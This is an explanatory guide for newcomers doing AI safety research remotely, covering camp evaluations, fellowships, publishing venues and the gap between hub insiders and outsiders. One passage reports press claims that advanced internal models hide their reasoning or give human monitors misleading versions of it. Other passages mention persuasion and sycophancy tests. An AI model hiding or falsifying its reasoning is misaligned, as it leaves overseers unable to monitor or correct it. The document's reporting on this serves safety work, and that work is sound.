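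Arb concentrated on camps 4 to 6, which all ran online and had ended long enough ago for participants' later careers to be visible. It looked up the publications of 101 participants and found that 21 (20.8%) had published nothing before the camp but had since published on AI or AI safety, not counting the camp project or anything that followed directly from it. Arb treated this as the optimistic figure, because it assumes that none of the 21 would have published without the camp. It then excluded everyone who already had research experience in AI or a related field, which left eight people (7.9%) whose careers had plausibly turned towards AI safety after the camp.

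Arb also surveyed participants from all the camps and got 24 replies. Four people (16.7%) said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research, and eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already taking. People with strong feelings are more likely to answer a survey, so 16.7% is probably too high. If the camp made no difference to anyone who didn't reply, the rate falls to four out of 249, or 1.6%, which is probably too low. The 7.9% from the publication records falls between the two and doesn't depend on who answered. Arb therefore estimated a range of 5% to 10% for future camps run the same way, with 70% confidence.

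To get the cost per new researcher, Arb divided the cost of a camp for 100 people by the number of new researchers it would produce:

| Cost of a camp for 100 people | If 10% become researchers | If 5% do |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $6,000 each | $12,000 each |
| $300,000 | $30,000 each | $60,000 each |

Arb summarised the cost per new researcher as $12,000 to $30,000, its two middle figures. It judged this slightly better value than funding a typical existing project, since a year's grant for a researcher costs more. At its target of $126,000, the twelfth camp would cost about $12,600 to $25,200 per new researcher if it had 100 participants and the same share of them became researchers.

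The estimate depends on a count of only eight people out of 101. A standard 95% interval for that share runs from about 4% to 15%, which widens the cost estimate to between $4,000 and $75,000. The interval accounts only for chance, and the larger doubt is whether the camp caused the change at all. Arb's assessment, like BlueDot's study of its 2022 course, has no comparison group, although the camp's rejected applicants could have provided a rough one.

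Counting publications can also miss participants who went into policy or who work at companies that publish little, so the true figure could be higher. But the 21 include anyone who published on AI, even if they don't work on safety.

Arb declared a conflict of interest because both its directors had attended the camp and have friends in the community. A third person did the investigation, but the directors and the camp's organisers could comment on the draft. The connection is closer than the declaration suggests, because Arb gives one of the directors as a typical example of the researchers for whom the camp was pivotal. One or two people make a noticeable difference to a count of four or eight. The investigator says the result was a surprise, because they had expected nearly everyone to be on a path into the field without the camp.

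The camp's organisers commented mostly on the framework. One rejected the idea of a pipeline in which people move from a beginners' programme to a harder one. The organiser wrote that participants arrive at every stage, including academics and software engineers who want to try safety research alongside their job, and that a former lead may later join someone else's team. The organiser saw MATS as serving different people with different resources. A MATS representative said that MATS aims to speed up people who are already committed, so counting conversions would undervalue it.

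Another reader questioned how much research the new researchers would go on to do. The investigator had suggested that each would do ten years of good work, which at $30,000 per researcher comes to about 333 researcher-years per million dollars. After an objection, the investigator discounted later years by 20% a year, which reduces ten years to about 4.5, and assumed that only half the recruits would become research scientists. This lowered the estimate to about 75 researcher-years, and a three-year delay before people start work would halve that. How a funder judges the camp therefore depends at least as much on these assumptions as on the count of eight.

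Arb's other findings are less dramatic but may be closer to what most participants can expect. Of 20 people who answered the question, 14 had listed their camp project on later applications, and two of those thought it had been crucial to getting a job or grant. The typical respondent was in touch with five people from the camp afterwards. Teams that continued their projects raised a total of about $600,000 in outside grants, usually starting with around $20,000.

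### Online and in person

Arb's figures come from online camps, so they cannot show whether people would have done better in person. One alumnus of the camp thought they would have. This alumnus most valued the "hero licence" the camp gave them, meaning the encouragement to believe that someone like them was allowed to work on the problem. They guessed that this "works 20x better in person" and that perhaps a quarter of their cohort needed it. The number 20 isn't literal, but the point is plausible, because a call with an agenda leaves little room for a respected researcher to tell a nervous newcomer to apply for something.

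The organisers argue that staying online lets in people who otherwise couldn't take part. An employed engineer with children can find ten hours a week, but probably can't spend three months in Berkeley. One participant, who had just left a job, joined an online camp and began spending time on EleutherAI's chat server because the mentors were there. That led to a cohort course, then MATS and about a year of independent research. People can evidently find a way into the community online if their mentor happens to be active in a group that is open to strangers.

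Some programmes bring people together only at the start. Mentorship for Alignment Research Students (MARS) is part-time and unpaid, and when yeedrag applied, its fellows spent the first two weeks in Cambridge. A similar programme for summer 2026, listed by Effective Altruism, asked for one week in person, then eight to ten weeks of remote work. This seems a sensible compromise, because a team that has met is more likely to notice when a member goes quiet. None of these programmes has randomly assigned applicants to online and in-person versions, which would be the best way to find out how much the time in person adds.

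### Which fellowships expect people to move

The paid, full-time fellowships are mostly in the hubs and are more selective than part-time remote programmes. They accept around 3% to 10% of applicants, compared with closer to 20% for the remote programmes, according to a roadmap quoted by cleverhack.

MATS prefers fellows to come to Berkeley or London, but will consider remote participation "for exceptional candidates on a case-by-case basis". Anthropic doesn't require fellows to work from an office, and its June 2026 listing allowed remote work within the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada. Its fellows can also use a workspace in London or one in Berkeley run by its partner Constellation. LASR Labs is full-time in London, and ERA is in person in Cambridge. Among policy fellowships, IAPS's *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027* requires everyone to spend two weeks in Washington and pays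 an extra $3,000 to those who join its Washington or London tracks, which implies that other fellows can work from elsewhere. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* says that it can sometimes make accommodations for candidates with exceptional profiles.

| Fellowship | Length | Location rule |
|---|---|---|
| MATS | 10 weeks in autumn 2026, 12 in winter 2027 | Berkeley or London, with rare remote exceptions |
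| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months | Berkeley, London, or remote in the US, UK or Canada |
| Astra | 5 months | Berkeley |
| LASR Labs | 13 weeks | London |
| ERA | 10 weeks | Cambridge, UK |
| IAPS | 3 months | Two weeks in Washington, then varies by track |
| GovAI winter fellowship, applied track | One winter round | UK, with adjustments for some exceptional candidates |

Allowing remote participation only for exceptional candidates does little for most remote applicants, because the people who qualify need the training least. Asking for an exception is still worthwhile, particularly for a senior engineer or an official with knowledge that the programme lacks.

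Remote programmes may also limit where people can apply from. Anthropic's fellows need permission to work full-time in one of the three countries, and Anthropic can't sponsor their visas. An engineer in Warsaw without that permission couldn't do the fellowship, even remotely. MATS expects people to travel, but it sponsors J-1 visas for the United States when fellows need them, and ERA covers visa costs. An in-person fellowship may therefore be more accessible to many people outside the three countries.

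The programmes also differ in funding. MATS paid $5,000 a month in autumn 2026 and covered housing, meals and travel, whereas SPAR pays nothing. Anthropic gives each fellow about $15,000 a month for computing. It says that over 65% of its more than 200 fellows have published work from the programme and that over 35% of past fellows later joined Anthropic full-time. Selection probably explains much of both figures, since the same roadmap estimates that only about 1.6% of Anthropic's applicants get in.

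Applying also takes time. yeedrag spent 22 hours applying to MATS, including a timed coding test and a work test, and got no offer. The Astra application took 17.5 hours, five of them on a research exercise that ended in a 30-minute presentation, and the ERA application took 3.5 hours. Both programmes made offers, and yeedrag chose Astra, partly to work in Berkeley. Someone who wants to stay at home could apply to many remote projects in the same time.

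### Choosing a project

SPAR advises that a project's fit with the applicant's skills and goals matters more than the mentor's profile. Famous mentors attract more applicants and may have less time. yeedrag recommends applying to about five projects, not only those with well-known names.

A good project description specifies what the team will have done by the end. For example, "Test whether three open-weight models give more false answers when the prompt offers a reward for agreeing with the user" gives a newcomer something to do in the first week and a clear result even if the answer is no, whereas "Study deception in language models" could take a decade. A project that copies a published method is safer still for a first attempt.

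The mentor's time matters as much as the topic. A SPAR mentor who gives the minimum of two hours a week to four mentees has half an hour for each, and less if that time includes reading drafts. Applicants can ask at the interview how many other people the mentor is supervising, who will answer questions between meetings, and what happened to the last project. It also helps to ask when the meetings will be, since a weekly 3am call is hard to keep up, and who will be an author on any paper.

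Most remote programmes let people choose a project before they commit. LASR Labs accepts fellows first and then matches teams with projects, which yeedrag considered risky for anyone with a specific topic in mind. People without one may prefer this approach.

### How remote teams fail

Mentors are volunteers with other jobs, and sometimes they stop responding. A mentee quoted by SPAR praises a mentor who kept up one-to-one calls even after starting an important new role, when another mentor might reasonably have stopped. An office team would notice an absence at once, but a remote team can't easily tell whether a mentor who hasn't replied for a week is gone or just busy. A team can protect itself by scheduling all the programme's meetings at the start and naming a second person to ask for help. If two meetings in a row fall through, the team should tell the programme's staff, who can sometimes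 find a replacement mentor in time.

A team with a vague research question may not notice the problem for weeks. Its members read papers for a month, raise new ideas on every call, and discover in week nine that they have been working on different problems. AI Safety Camp plans to examine research assumptions more rigorously when it assesses projects, which should catch some vague questions before anyone joins. A team that has already started can write down, by the end of the second week, the one table or graph it hopes to produce. If the members can't agree on its columns or axes, they don't yet share a clear question.

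Unpaid teams lose members so often that it is better to plan for it. If four people each independently have a one-in-five chance of dropping out, the chance that all four finish is about 41% (0.8⁴). People usually leave without announcing it. Exams or a work deadline take up a week, the person is embarrassed to have nothing to show, and missing the next call is easier than explaining. Weekly progress forms like Apart's help because a blank form is visible. A short message asking whether the person would like a smaller task may bring them back.

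Arb found few complaints in its survey of AI Safety Camp, all about disappointing results or team organisation. As with courses, people who stopped participating probably didn't respond, so counting each team's members in the first and last weeks would be more informative, including for applicants.

A team should divide its work so that each part can stand alone. If one person builds a dataset that another needs for experiments, both parts stop when the first person leaves. If each person instead tests a different model with the same code, a departure only removes one row from the results. A team that has shrunk to two by week six can still cut the project to a single experiment and publish a short account of what happened, which will help both members more than an ambitious paper they never finish.

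## Publishing and being noticed from a distance

A newcomer can put a finished write-up online the same day, but the venue affects who checks it and who is likely to see it. Much of the public discussion of AI safety research takes place on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the EA Forum, which serves the effective altruism movement. Papers mostly go to arXiv, a free server where researchers post work before peer review. Workshops, public code and open research chats can reach people who would not read a stranger's essay.

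### How LessWrong treats a first post

LessWrong's moderators read every newcomer's first post and first comment before it appears. A notice tells new users that a first post is "a bit like an application" to a university. New users can make only three comments a day and one post a week until readers have voted for their work. Moderators hold writing about AI to a higher standard because so many newcomers want to discuss it. In the first weeks of screening comments, moderators rejected about nine a day, while two or three from newish users met the bar, so roughly one in five got through. One moderator worried that the notice would put off the most conscientious people, who were also the most likely to have written something good.

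Rejected authors get feedback, and their work goes on a public page without their names so that others can check the moderators' decisions. The new user's guide on LessWrong recommends a clear introduction and evidence that the author knows the earlier arguments on the topic. It also points newcomers to the open threads, where standards are much lower and anyone can ask whether somebody has already written about an idea. This lets a person with no colleagues in the field find out easily before spending a month on it.

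After a post appears, votes decide how long it stays visible. The total is called karma, and users who have earned more karma themselves cast stronger votes. According to the FAQ on LessWrong, the list of latest posts uses the same formula as the technology site Hacker News, which in its commonly published form is:

score = (votes − 1) / (hours since posting + 2)^1.8

With this formula, a two-hour-old post with 10 points scores about 0.74, and a day-old post needs about 262 points to match it. LessWrong has since redesigned its homepage, and its constants may differ, but the first few hours matter under any formula that lowers a post's score as it ages. An author in Sydney or Warsaw may therefore do better to publish when North American readers are awake. First-time authors can't choose when their post appears, because a moderator has to approve it first.

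Early votes also influence later ones. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) randomly gave a single upvote to some of about 101,000 new comments on a news site. The next reader was 32% more likely to upvote those comments, and their final ratings were 25% higher on average. LessWrong forbids asking people for upvotes, so the legitimate way to use this effect is to show a draft to a few knowledgeable people, some of whom will probably read the final version on the day it comes out.

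Moderators also choose which posts appear on the front page. They look for posts that are broadly relevant, will still matter in a few years, and try to explain rather than persuade. Other posts stay on the author's personal blog, which most visitors don't see by default. Each week the moderators pick about three front-page posts and email them to subscribers. In January 2025 the email had more than 30,000 subscribers, and over half typically opened it.

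LessWrong's recommendations give older posts another chance to be read. *Thoughts on developing a frontpage Recommendation algorithm for LW* describes a rule that gave half the recommended slots to posts more than a year old, 30% to posts between a month and a year old, and 20% to newer posts. This reduced clicks, but the developer preferred that to letting the site drift towards clickbait. The rule helps careful posts that few people noticed in their first week, although they still need enough votes for the software to select them.

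### From LessWrong to the Alignment Forum

The team behind LessWrong also runs the Alignment Forum, which has a much smaller and more specialised readership. The sites share accounts and a database but count karma separately. Everything on the Alignment Forum also appears on LessWrong, but a LessWrong post appears on the Alignment Forum only if a member or administrator promotes it.

According to the AI Alignment Forum's 2021 *Welcome & FAQ!*, between 50 and 100 members can post freely and promote other people's work. Working professionally on alignment doesn't guarantee membership. Non-members can post on LessWrong and hope for promotion, or submit directly to the Alignment Forum. Moderators promise to decide on direct submissions within three days and to give at least one sentence of explanation if they reject one. Meanwhile, the piece appears on LessWrong, where readers' reactions can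 help the moderators decide. Submitting directly is the better choice for an unknown author, because promotion depends on a member happening to notice the post.

The direct route came after complaints that the forum was opaque. In *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*, a doctoral student working on interpretability, who had a relevant publication record, describes applying twice in 2020 and hearing nothing. The student got an answer only after a co-author who was already a member contacted a moderator he knew. The pair eventually published through the co-author's account, so the student couldn't answer comments on their own work. In reply to the post, a moderator explained that the team treated applications as information for deciding whom to invite, and invited almost nobody without a long record of good work.

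The EA Forum is easier to enter because anyone can post there and moderators check only each new user's first post or comment. The forum suits work on policy, careers and the field itself better than technical results. According to the EA Forum guide for newcomers, moderators often move first posts off the front page for breaking the forum's norms, so they advise newcomers to begin with something smaller than a post. An author needs more than 100 karma to add co-authors without help from staff.

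### Rules on AI-written text

Many newcomers now draft with a language model, which can get their work rejected before a human has considered its argument.

| Where | AI-written text |
|---|---|
| LessWrong, first post | Not allowed |
| LessWrong, established users | Allowed in labelled blocks; software rejects posts with too much of it elsewhere |
| EA Forum | Allowed, with an automatic label showing roughly how much of the post AI wrote |
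| arXiv | Allowed, but authors risk a one-year ban if they clearly didn't check it |

LessWrong's 2026 policy defines AI-written text broadly. The definition includes text that a person wrote and a model substantially revised, as well as text that a model wrote and a person edited. It excludes light editing by a model, code, and facts that the author found with a model's help. The moderators' main reason is that readers take a post as evidence of what its author believes. An author who is asked why they are so confident about a claim needs a better answer than that a model wrote the sentence.

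Neel Nanda, a well-known interpretability researcher, objected that the rule would force him to label several of his most popular posts, because he often dictates a draft, has a model tidy it up and then edits the result. Moderators replied that those posts were fine and the detector had not flagged them. An established author can raise such an objection in public, but a newcomer whose first post sets off the detector is likely to be rejected automatically.

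The rule is harder on people who don't write fluent English. LessWrong's moderators advise them to write in their own language and ask a model for a word-for-word translation. The moderators don't explain how this fits with the ban for first-time authors, so it's safer to message them before submitting. The EA Forum, which began labelling posts automatically in July 2026, allows non-native speakers to have a model redraft a post. Authors can see the label in advance by saving a draft.

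### arXiv and workshops

A paper on arXiv is easier to cite than a forum post and easier to find for researchers unfamiliar with LessWrong. But first-time submitters need an endorsement from an established author in the relevant subject. Until January 2026, an academic email address was enough for many people. The Next Web describes the requirement as a way to reduce submissions from accounts created solely to publish AI-generated papers.

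The endorsement rule also blocks people who have done nothing wrong but don't know an established author to ask, and these are often the people who most need a public record. In *Open Letter* (2026), for example, an independent researcher describes challenging the rule in January 2026 and proposing that arXiv provisionally hold papers without an endorsement while its staff review them. The researcher also disclosed a disability and asked for an accommodation, and arXiv answered that it could not make exceptions. The letter gives only the researcher's side of the dispute.

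A newcomer who needs an endorsement can ask a mentor from a remote research programme, who is the obvious choice. Otherwise, they can ask a researcher whose paper they have replicated, since that person has some reason to look at the work. A newcomer who can't find an endorser can upload the paper to Zenodo, an open repository that gives each file a permanent identifier, and link to it from a forum post. Few people browse Zenodo for AI safety papers, so readers will mostly come from the forum post.

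arXiv bans authors for careless use of AI only when there is "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", such as citations to papers that don't exist, its scientific director told CERN Courier (2026). The ban lasts a year, and afterwards the author may only submit papers that a reputable peer-reviewed venue has already accepted, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*. The acceptance requirement could keep an independent researcher off arXiv for much longer than a year.

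Workshops at the large machine-learning conferences assign a few reviewers to read each submission, which neither the forums nor arXiv do. Workshops usually take short papers and unfinished work, and acceptance rarely prevents publishing a longer version elsewhere. Many hide authors' names from reviewers. Rules on presenting remotely differ between workshops and change from year to year, and some require an author to attend in person, so it helps to check the rules and the registration fee before submitting.

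### Code and open research chats

Someone unknown to researchers can get their attention by contributing to public code, without writing an essay. A developer might fix a bug in a widely used interpretability library or add a test to the UK AI Security Institute's open collection of evaluations. The maintainer has a practical reason to read the change, and the exchange stays public, so a later employer can see how the developer responds to corrections. Small, useful changes are the best start, because a maintainer would have to check every line of a large, unrequested change from a stranger.

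EleutherAI runs the best-known open research chat, a Discord server with channels for general research discussion and for particular projects. Newcomers can read along, find out what a project needs and offer to do it. EleutherAI became a nonprofit with paid staff in 2023, but outsiders can still follow much of its work. The server is for people doing research rather than for beginners' questions, so it's most useful after a course or a first project. A message that nobody answers within an hour or two may be buried. A question about a particular result usually gets a better response than a general offer to help.

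### Why good work goes unread

LessWrong published 748 posts in November 2025, about 25 a day. Its parent organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, reported that new content had more than tripled that year, much of it in breach of the site's AI rules. arXiv passed 30,000 submissions in a month for the first time in March 2026, more than double the 2020 figure. Nobody reads all of this, so people choose what to read by title, author and recommendation.

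People who have worked alone for two years often use their own terms, which makes their work hard to find. A researcher searching for "reward hacking" won't find an essay about "incentive capture dynamics" even if the idea is the same. Readers who do find it have to learn the terms before they can judge whether the work contains anything new, and most will stop. For the same reason, the author may not discover that somebody has already published the idea.

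Even clear work suffers when readers don't recognise the author's name. In *Nobel and Novice*, Huber, Inoua, Kerschbamer and colleagues (2022) invited more than 3,300 researchers to review the same finance paper, written by a Nobel laureate and a little-known junior colleague. Of the reviewers who saw only the junior author's name, 65% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 23% of those who saw only the laureate's. About 39% of researchers agreed to review the paper when the invitation named the laureate, compared with about 31% when it named the junior author. A Nobel prize is an extreme case, and reviewers in other fields may behave differently.

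The effect also appears in computer science, with less famous names. Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Reviewer bias in single- versus double-blind peer review*, studied 500 submissions to a data-mining conference. Two reviewers of each paper could see who wrote it and two could not. Seeing a famous author's name multiplied the odds of a favourable recommendation by about 1.6, which would raise a 30% chance to about 41%. Seeing a top university had a similar effect. This is a good argument for workshops with anonymous review over the forums, which display each author's name and karma.

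In November 2025, 41 writers paid to spend the month at Lightcone's Berkeley campus and publish every day. By Lightcone's figures, their 212 LessWrong posts averaged 50 karma, compared with 27.8 for everyone else's, and they wrote 11 of the month's top 20. Being in a hub may explain some of the difference, but people who pay to write every day for a month are probably better and more experienced writers than average, and some already had readers. Living among other LessWrong users may also have brought extra votes, but these figures can't be used to separate that effect from the writers' skill and existing readership. A useful comparison group would be applicants of similar standing who wrote daily from home.

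Readers take a known co-author or a trusted person's recommendation as a sign that somebody competent has checked the work. Remote authors often lack both, so they need to make their work easy for a stranger to check.

### Three people whose online work was noticed

These cases are on record because they succeeded. Nobody keeps a list of people who wrote equally good posts and heard nothing, so the cases show what is possible but not how likely it is.

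In August 2020, a blogger who writes as nostalgebraist posted *interpreting GPT: the logit lens* on LessWrong. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and normally only the last layer's output is decoded into a prediction. nostalgebraist decoded the intermediate layers in the same way, which showed the prediction forming layer by layer. Readers had no real name or employer to go on, but they could reproduce the result with a few lines of code. Belrose and colleagues published a more reliable version, the tuned lens, in 2023, and interpretability researchers still use the original as a quick first check.

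Connor Leahy's attempt to replicate a model in Munich led to a career in AI safety, which later took him to a hub. In 2019, as a student, he tried to replicate the largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI had held back over fears of misuse, and announced that he would release his copy. In *The Hacker Learns to Trust* (2019), he describes how conversations with people at OpenAI and in the safety community changed his mind, and admits that the copy was weaker than the original anyway. The next year he helped found EleutherAI, whose volunteers built a large public training dataset and a series of open models that safety researchers could study. He later co-founded Conjecture, an AI safety company in London.

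Steven Byrnes, a physicist in the Boston area, began writing about brain-like AI on LessWrong as a hobby. After a couple of years of regular posts, he got funding to do it full-time. He still works from Boston, a borderline AI safety hub. He had spent years answering comments in detail, so a funder could see how he reasoned without meeting him.

All three produced something that others could use or test, and two of them needed years of steady public work.

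### From draft to response

In this invented example, an engineer in Warsaw has read the FAR.AI study that Begmuratov replicated, on whether models will try to persuade people of harmful ideas. The engineer wants to know whether the models behave the same way in Polish.

The engineer first repeats the English test on three open-weight models to check that the results roughly match the published ones. This gives readers a reason to trust the code before they see new results, and it links the engineer's unfamiliar name to a study they may already know. The engineer then translates the prompts, has a Polish-speaking friend check the translations, and runs 100 prompts in each language on each model.

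The first draft, "Linguistic Value Drift in Persuasive Systems", opens with a history of propaganda. The second, "One open-weight model argues for conspiracy theories less often in Polish than in English", opens with the result. The model tried to argue for them on 90 of 100 English prompts and 70 of 100 Polish ones, a gap of 20 percentage points (95% interval about 9 to 31). The other two models showed no clear difference. Someone who reads only the second draft's title and first paragraph learns its main finding.

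The engineer publishes the prompts, the raw outputs, the exact version of each model and a script that rebuilds the table. Because this is the engineer's first post on LessWrong, they write the text without AI help and wait for approval.

Next, the engineer writes to the first author of the original study, who is often a junior researcher and the person who knows the code best:

> I reran your persuasion test on three open-weight models and added Polish. One of them attempts persuasion on 90% of the English prompts but only 70% of the Polish ones. Have you checked whether your grading model works in languages other than English? The prompts and outputs are at the link below.

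The recipient can answer in one line, and the question shows that the engineer understands where the result might be wrong. The message doesn't ask for a call, a mentor or a job. The engineer sends a different question to one other person, who has published on multilingual testing, rather than the same message to twenty people. If neither replies within two weeks, one short reminder is reasonable. After that, the engineer should assume both recipients are busy.

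Suppose the first author replies that the grader, a model that decides whether each output counts as an attempt, had never been tested in Polish. The engineer reads all 30 Polish outputs that the grader marked as "no attempt" and finds that 12 were attempts. The same check on the ten English outputs finds no errors. The Polish figure rises to 82, the gap shrinks to 8 points, and the interval runs from about −2 to 18, so the data no longer show a clear difference between the languages.

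The engineer should put this correction at the top of the post, change the title, and thank the person who raised the problem. LessWrong's guide for new users lists applauding people who say "oops" among the site's customs. A public correction also gives future collaborators better evidence of how someone works than a result nobody challenged. The new finding is more useful than the old one because anyone running the test in another language now knows to check the grader first. The engineer can offer the hand-labelled Polish outputs to the original authors to add to their code.

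If nobody replies, the engineer could still present the finished study to the evals reading group that BlueDot sponsors. An hour with people who chose to come may bring more useful criticism than a week on the front page.

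## Keeping up with what people in the hubs know

The Warsaw engineer in the example learned about the untested grader because the study's first author answered a message. Anyone who shared an office with that author could have heard about it over lunch. A lot of useful knowledge in AI safety spreads between people who happen to talk to each other, and some of it never gets written down.

Remote researchers face two knowledge gaps. One is between employees of companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI and everyone else, including researchers who live a few streets away. The other is between well-connected people, most of whom live in hubs, and people who know few others in the field. Moving to Berkeley narrows the second gap much more than the first.

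| What people miss | Who knows first | How someone far away can learn some of it |
|---|---|---|
| Unpublished results and failed experiments | The team that ran them, then its friends | Asking the people most likely to have tried |
| Models not yet released | Company staff and a few outside testers | Companies' safety reports, press coverage |
| Who is working on what | People who share an office or a seminar | Fellowship project lists, online reviews of the field, calls |
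| What funders and employers want | Grant-makers, hiring managers and people they know | Calls for proposals, job adverts, feedback on rejections |
| Research judgement | People who work beside good researchers | A mentor, authors who answer questions, their own experiments |

Researchers who hear news late can lose months of work. In late 2025, Google DeepMind announced that it was pulling back from some of its interpretability work, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Researchers who knew the team may well have expected this, but a newcomer who had just spent six months learning the techniques would have found out only from the announcement.

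### What working inside a company is worth

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit in Berkeley, estimated the value of inside information in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (May 2026). He imagined choosing between a job at a company like OpenAI or Anthropic, with all the private information that normally comes with it, and a crystal ball that shows him everything he would otherwise know about AI n months from now, including rumours. He guessed that the two would be equally useful for making AI go well if n were 2.5. The company staff he asked gave a similar median answer, though he did not survey them systematically.

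He also guesses that a technical employee's foresight is more than halfway from that of someone like him to that of the company's chief executive. If months of foresight simply add up, even the chief executive is less than five months ahead of him.

Shlegeris thinks the most valuable private information is about safety work itself: how companies train models to behave well, which problems keep coming up, and what staff do about them. His main example is character training, which shapes a model's personality and values. Outsiders know little about how companies carry it out or combine it with the reinforcement learning that makes models more capable. Employees can also judge which colleagues would make good decisions in a crisis. Some company staff told him that inside information had moderately changed their views on misalignment risk, while others said it had changed them little.

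Early knowledge of what new models can do comes second. OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept its first reasoning model, o1, secret for ten months. But Shlegeris thought that by May 2026 competition had pushed companies to release models soon after finishing them, so employees were no longer far ahead. Employees can also misjudge their own products. For example, the public reaction to ChatGPT surprised the people who had built it.

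Shlegeris ranks algorithms and model designs last. He thinks no publicly known change to model architecture since GPT-1 matters much for understanding alignment. He points out that models with downloadable weights were not far behind the companies' own, which suggests the companies were not hiding much. He lists a few exceptions, including the early use of reinforcement learning on a model's written reasoning, which OpenAI at first kept quiet about.

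Shlegeris says he is not very sure of the overall figure, and some replies to his post give reasons to think it is too low. One commenter, apparently with inside experience, wrote that people in a company may work on an idea for years before anyone knows whether it will succeed, and that companies have kept many trade secrets. They couldn't reconcile this with how close open models were to closed ones, and suspected that some open models had learned from the outputs of closed ones. Another commenter pointed out that employees learn most by running their own experiments, so reading a company's internal documents would not be enough. The estimate also deliberately covers only information. In *Should you work at a frontier AI company*, 80,000 Hours lists other advantages of being inside, such as stronger models, more computing power and better collaborators.

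### Six months later

Shlegeris expected the gap to shrink at first, as competition forced quick releases, and then to grow. If one company pulled clearly ahead, perhaps because its AI systems were speeding up its research, it would have less reason to release its best models, and its staff might gossip less. Public products would also reveal less about the models behind them. A two-month delay would then matter more, because more would happen in that time. He worried that public comment might arrive after companies had made irreversible decisions.

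In November 2026 the growth seemed to have started. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that both companies had models far more powerful than any they had released, and that staff were debating whether to keep future ones for internal use. Mills drew on more than two dozen sources, most of them unnamed. Shlegeris had expected a company to hold models back because it felt safe from competitors, but Mills's sources said these two rivals were doing so because they struggled to make the models safe enough to release.

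This undermines one of the main reasons for the 2.5-month figure, which was that outsiders could use a new model soon after employees could. It also matters for the kind of information Shlegeris ranked highest, because Mills's sources described the most advanced internal models hiding their reasoning or writing a misleading version of it for human monitors. Someone who studies how to monitor models needs to know this and can't observe it in a weaker public model. A new estimate would probably be higher, but nobody seems to have published one.

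Outside testers can't fully close the gap either. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) found that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators publish, because they feared that findings could reveal trade secrets. Press reports help people far from the hubs, since a researcher in Denver can read Mills's article as soon as one in Berkeley can. However, a report based on anonymous sources contains no experimental details, so nobody can build on it directly.

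### The gap that nobody has measured

The 2.5-month figure applies to someone unusually well connected. Shlegeris talks to company researchers "all the time". People he knows through AI safety usually tell him only what their employer would approve of, but others occasionally let slip what sound like important secrets. He says the answer is presumably different for many of his readers. A person in Warsaw who knows nobody at a company would probably gain more from the same job, because it would also close the gap between that person and Shlegeris. His figure doesn't measure that gap, and nobody else appears to have measured it.

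In one small exchange, a policy researcher living in Washington, who had last spent much time in the Bay Area in September 2023, asked members of Constellation, the Berkeley workspace, what had changed in technical safety since then. The researcher published nine replies with the members' permission. Most named topics anyone could have found in published papers, such as AI control, which aims to keep a model from doing harm even if it is trying to. Only two mentioned things a remote reader could not have looked up: unpublished experiments at Redwood, and rumours of failed attempts at scalable oversight, which means supervising AI on tasks that people can't easily check.

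The respondents wrote briefly and knew their replies might become public, so they probably left out the most sensitive news. Even so, the replies suggest that much of what people learn in a hub is which work deserves attention. A remote researcher can read the same papers but may take months to work out which ones have changed what other people are doing.

Hub residents keep up with what others there know with little effort. Constellation hosts more than 200 researchers and holds weekly talks, and its *Unsupervised Learning* describes a day of discussions and dinner with people from OpenAI, METR and Anthropic.

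A funder could measure the second gap cheaply by choosing twenty results from the past year and asking researchers inside and outside the hubs when they first heard of each. If people in the hubs typically heard in March and equally experienced people elsewhere heard in May, the gap for published work would be two months. The survey should also include a few failed experiments, with the permission of the teams that ran them, because people outside the hubs may never hear of those.

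### Why knowledge stays private

The most obvious reason for a company to hold back safety research is commercial. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a summer 2025 essay by a MATS fellow, explains that a technique that makes a model more reliable also makes it easier to sell, and that a company may look bad if it publishes a problem without a solution. A former OpenAI policy researcher told the fellow that such papers had become much harder to publish. Another former employee, quoted by Transformer, recalled an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who reviewed papers, mostly for how they would look.

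Publication rules and their effects vary. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Two Anthropic researchers said staff there were fairly free to publish but weighed the benefit against the effort. At OpenAI, one former employee wrote that most safety work went unpublished, while a current researcher, Leo Gao, said most of the research relevant to existential risk was published. Both could be right, because much of OpenAI's safety work is about everyday misuse rather than existential risk. Gao also acknowledged being unusually willing to ignore pressure.

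Commercial secrecy can widen the second gap as well as the first. A former OpenAI employee said that breakthroughs tend to "diffuse around informally", so friends of the staff may hear of a result before the paper is published.

Some researchers don't share their ideas because they fear helping companies build dangerous systems faster. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations in the field, has kept its research private by default since 2018. In *Private alignment research sharing and coordination* (2022), porby, an independent researcher, wrote that an outsider with a risky idea can't ask in public whether anyone has already tried it, and has nobody to ask in private. porby proposed a shared archive with different levels of access, and contacted about a dozen people in the field. None wanted to run it, and porby concluded that people at large organisations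 would not put anything there that they wouldn't publish openly.

Newcomers probably worry about this more than they need to. Researchers who work on the most capable models point out that useful ideas for improving them are hard to find and even harder to get adopted. People far from that work often overestimate how new their ideas are because they can't see what others have already tried.

Some knowledge also stays in the comments on private drafts. Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to LessWrong, wrote in *Why is so much discussion happening in private Google Docs* that AI safety drafts often attracted ten times as many comments as a typical Alignment Forum post, some of them from people who almost never wrote in public. Many of those comments disappeared when the author finished the paper. Dai had learned of a couple of important drafts only by accident and had to ask for an invitation.

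Sharing early drafts privately lets authors choose the critics most likely to help and fix embarrassing mistakes before strangers see them. One defender of the practice called it a sensible division of labour, in which a small group refines early work and the public sees the finished version. The same person acknowledged that its biggest risk is shutting out people who could contribute, and suggested that members of these networks watch for good comments from outsiders. Someone replied that people generally don't do this.

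A closed group can also share an assumption that nobody in it questions. One person who gained access to a small sample of unpublished documents on AI governance found the same assumption in all of them, that companies could build safe and competitive systems if they spent enough on safety. Many technical researchers doubted this at the time, but the two groups were writing in different places.

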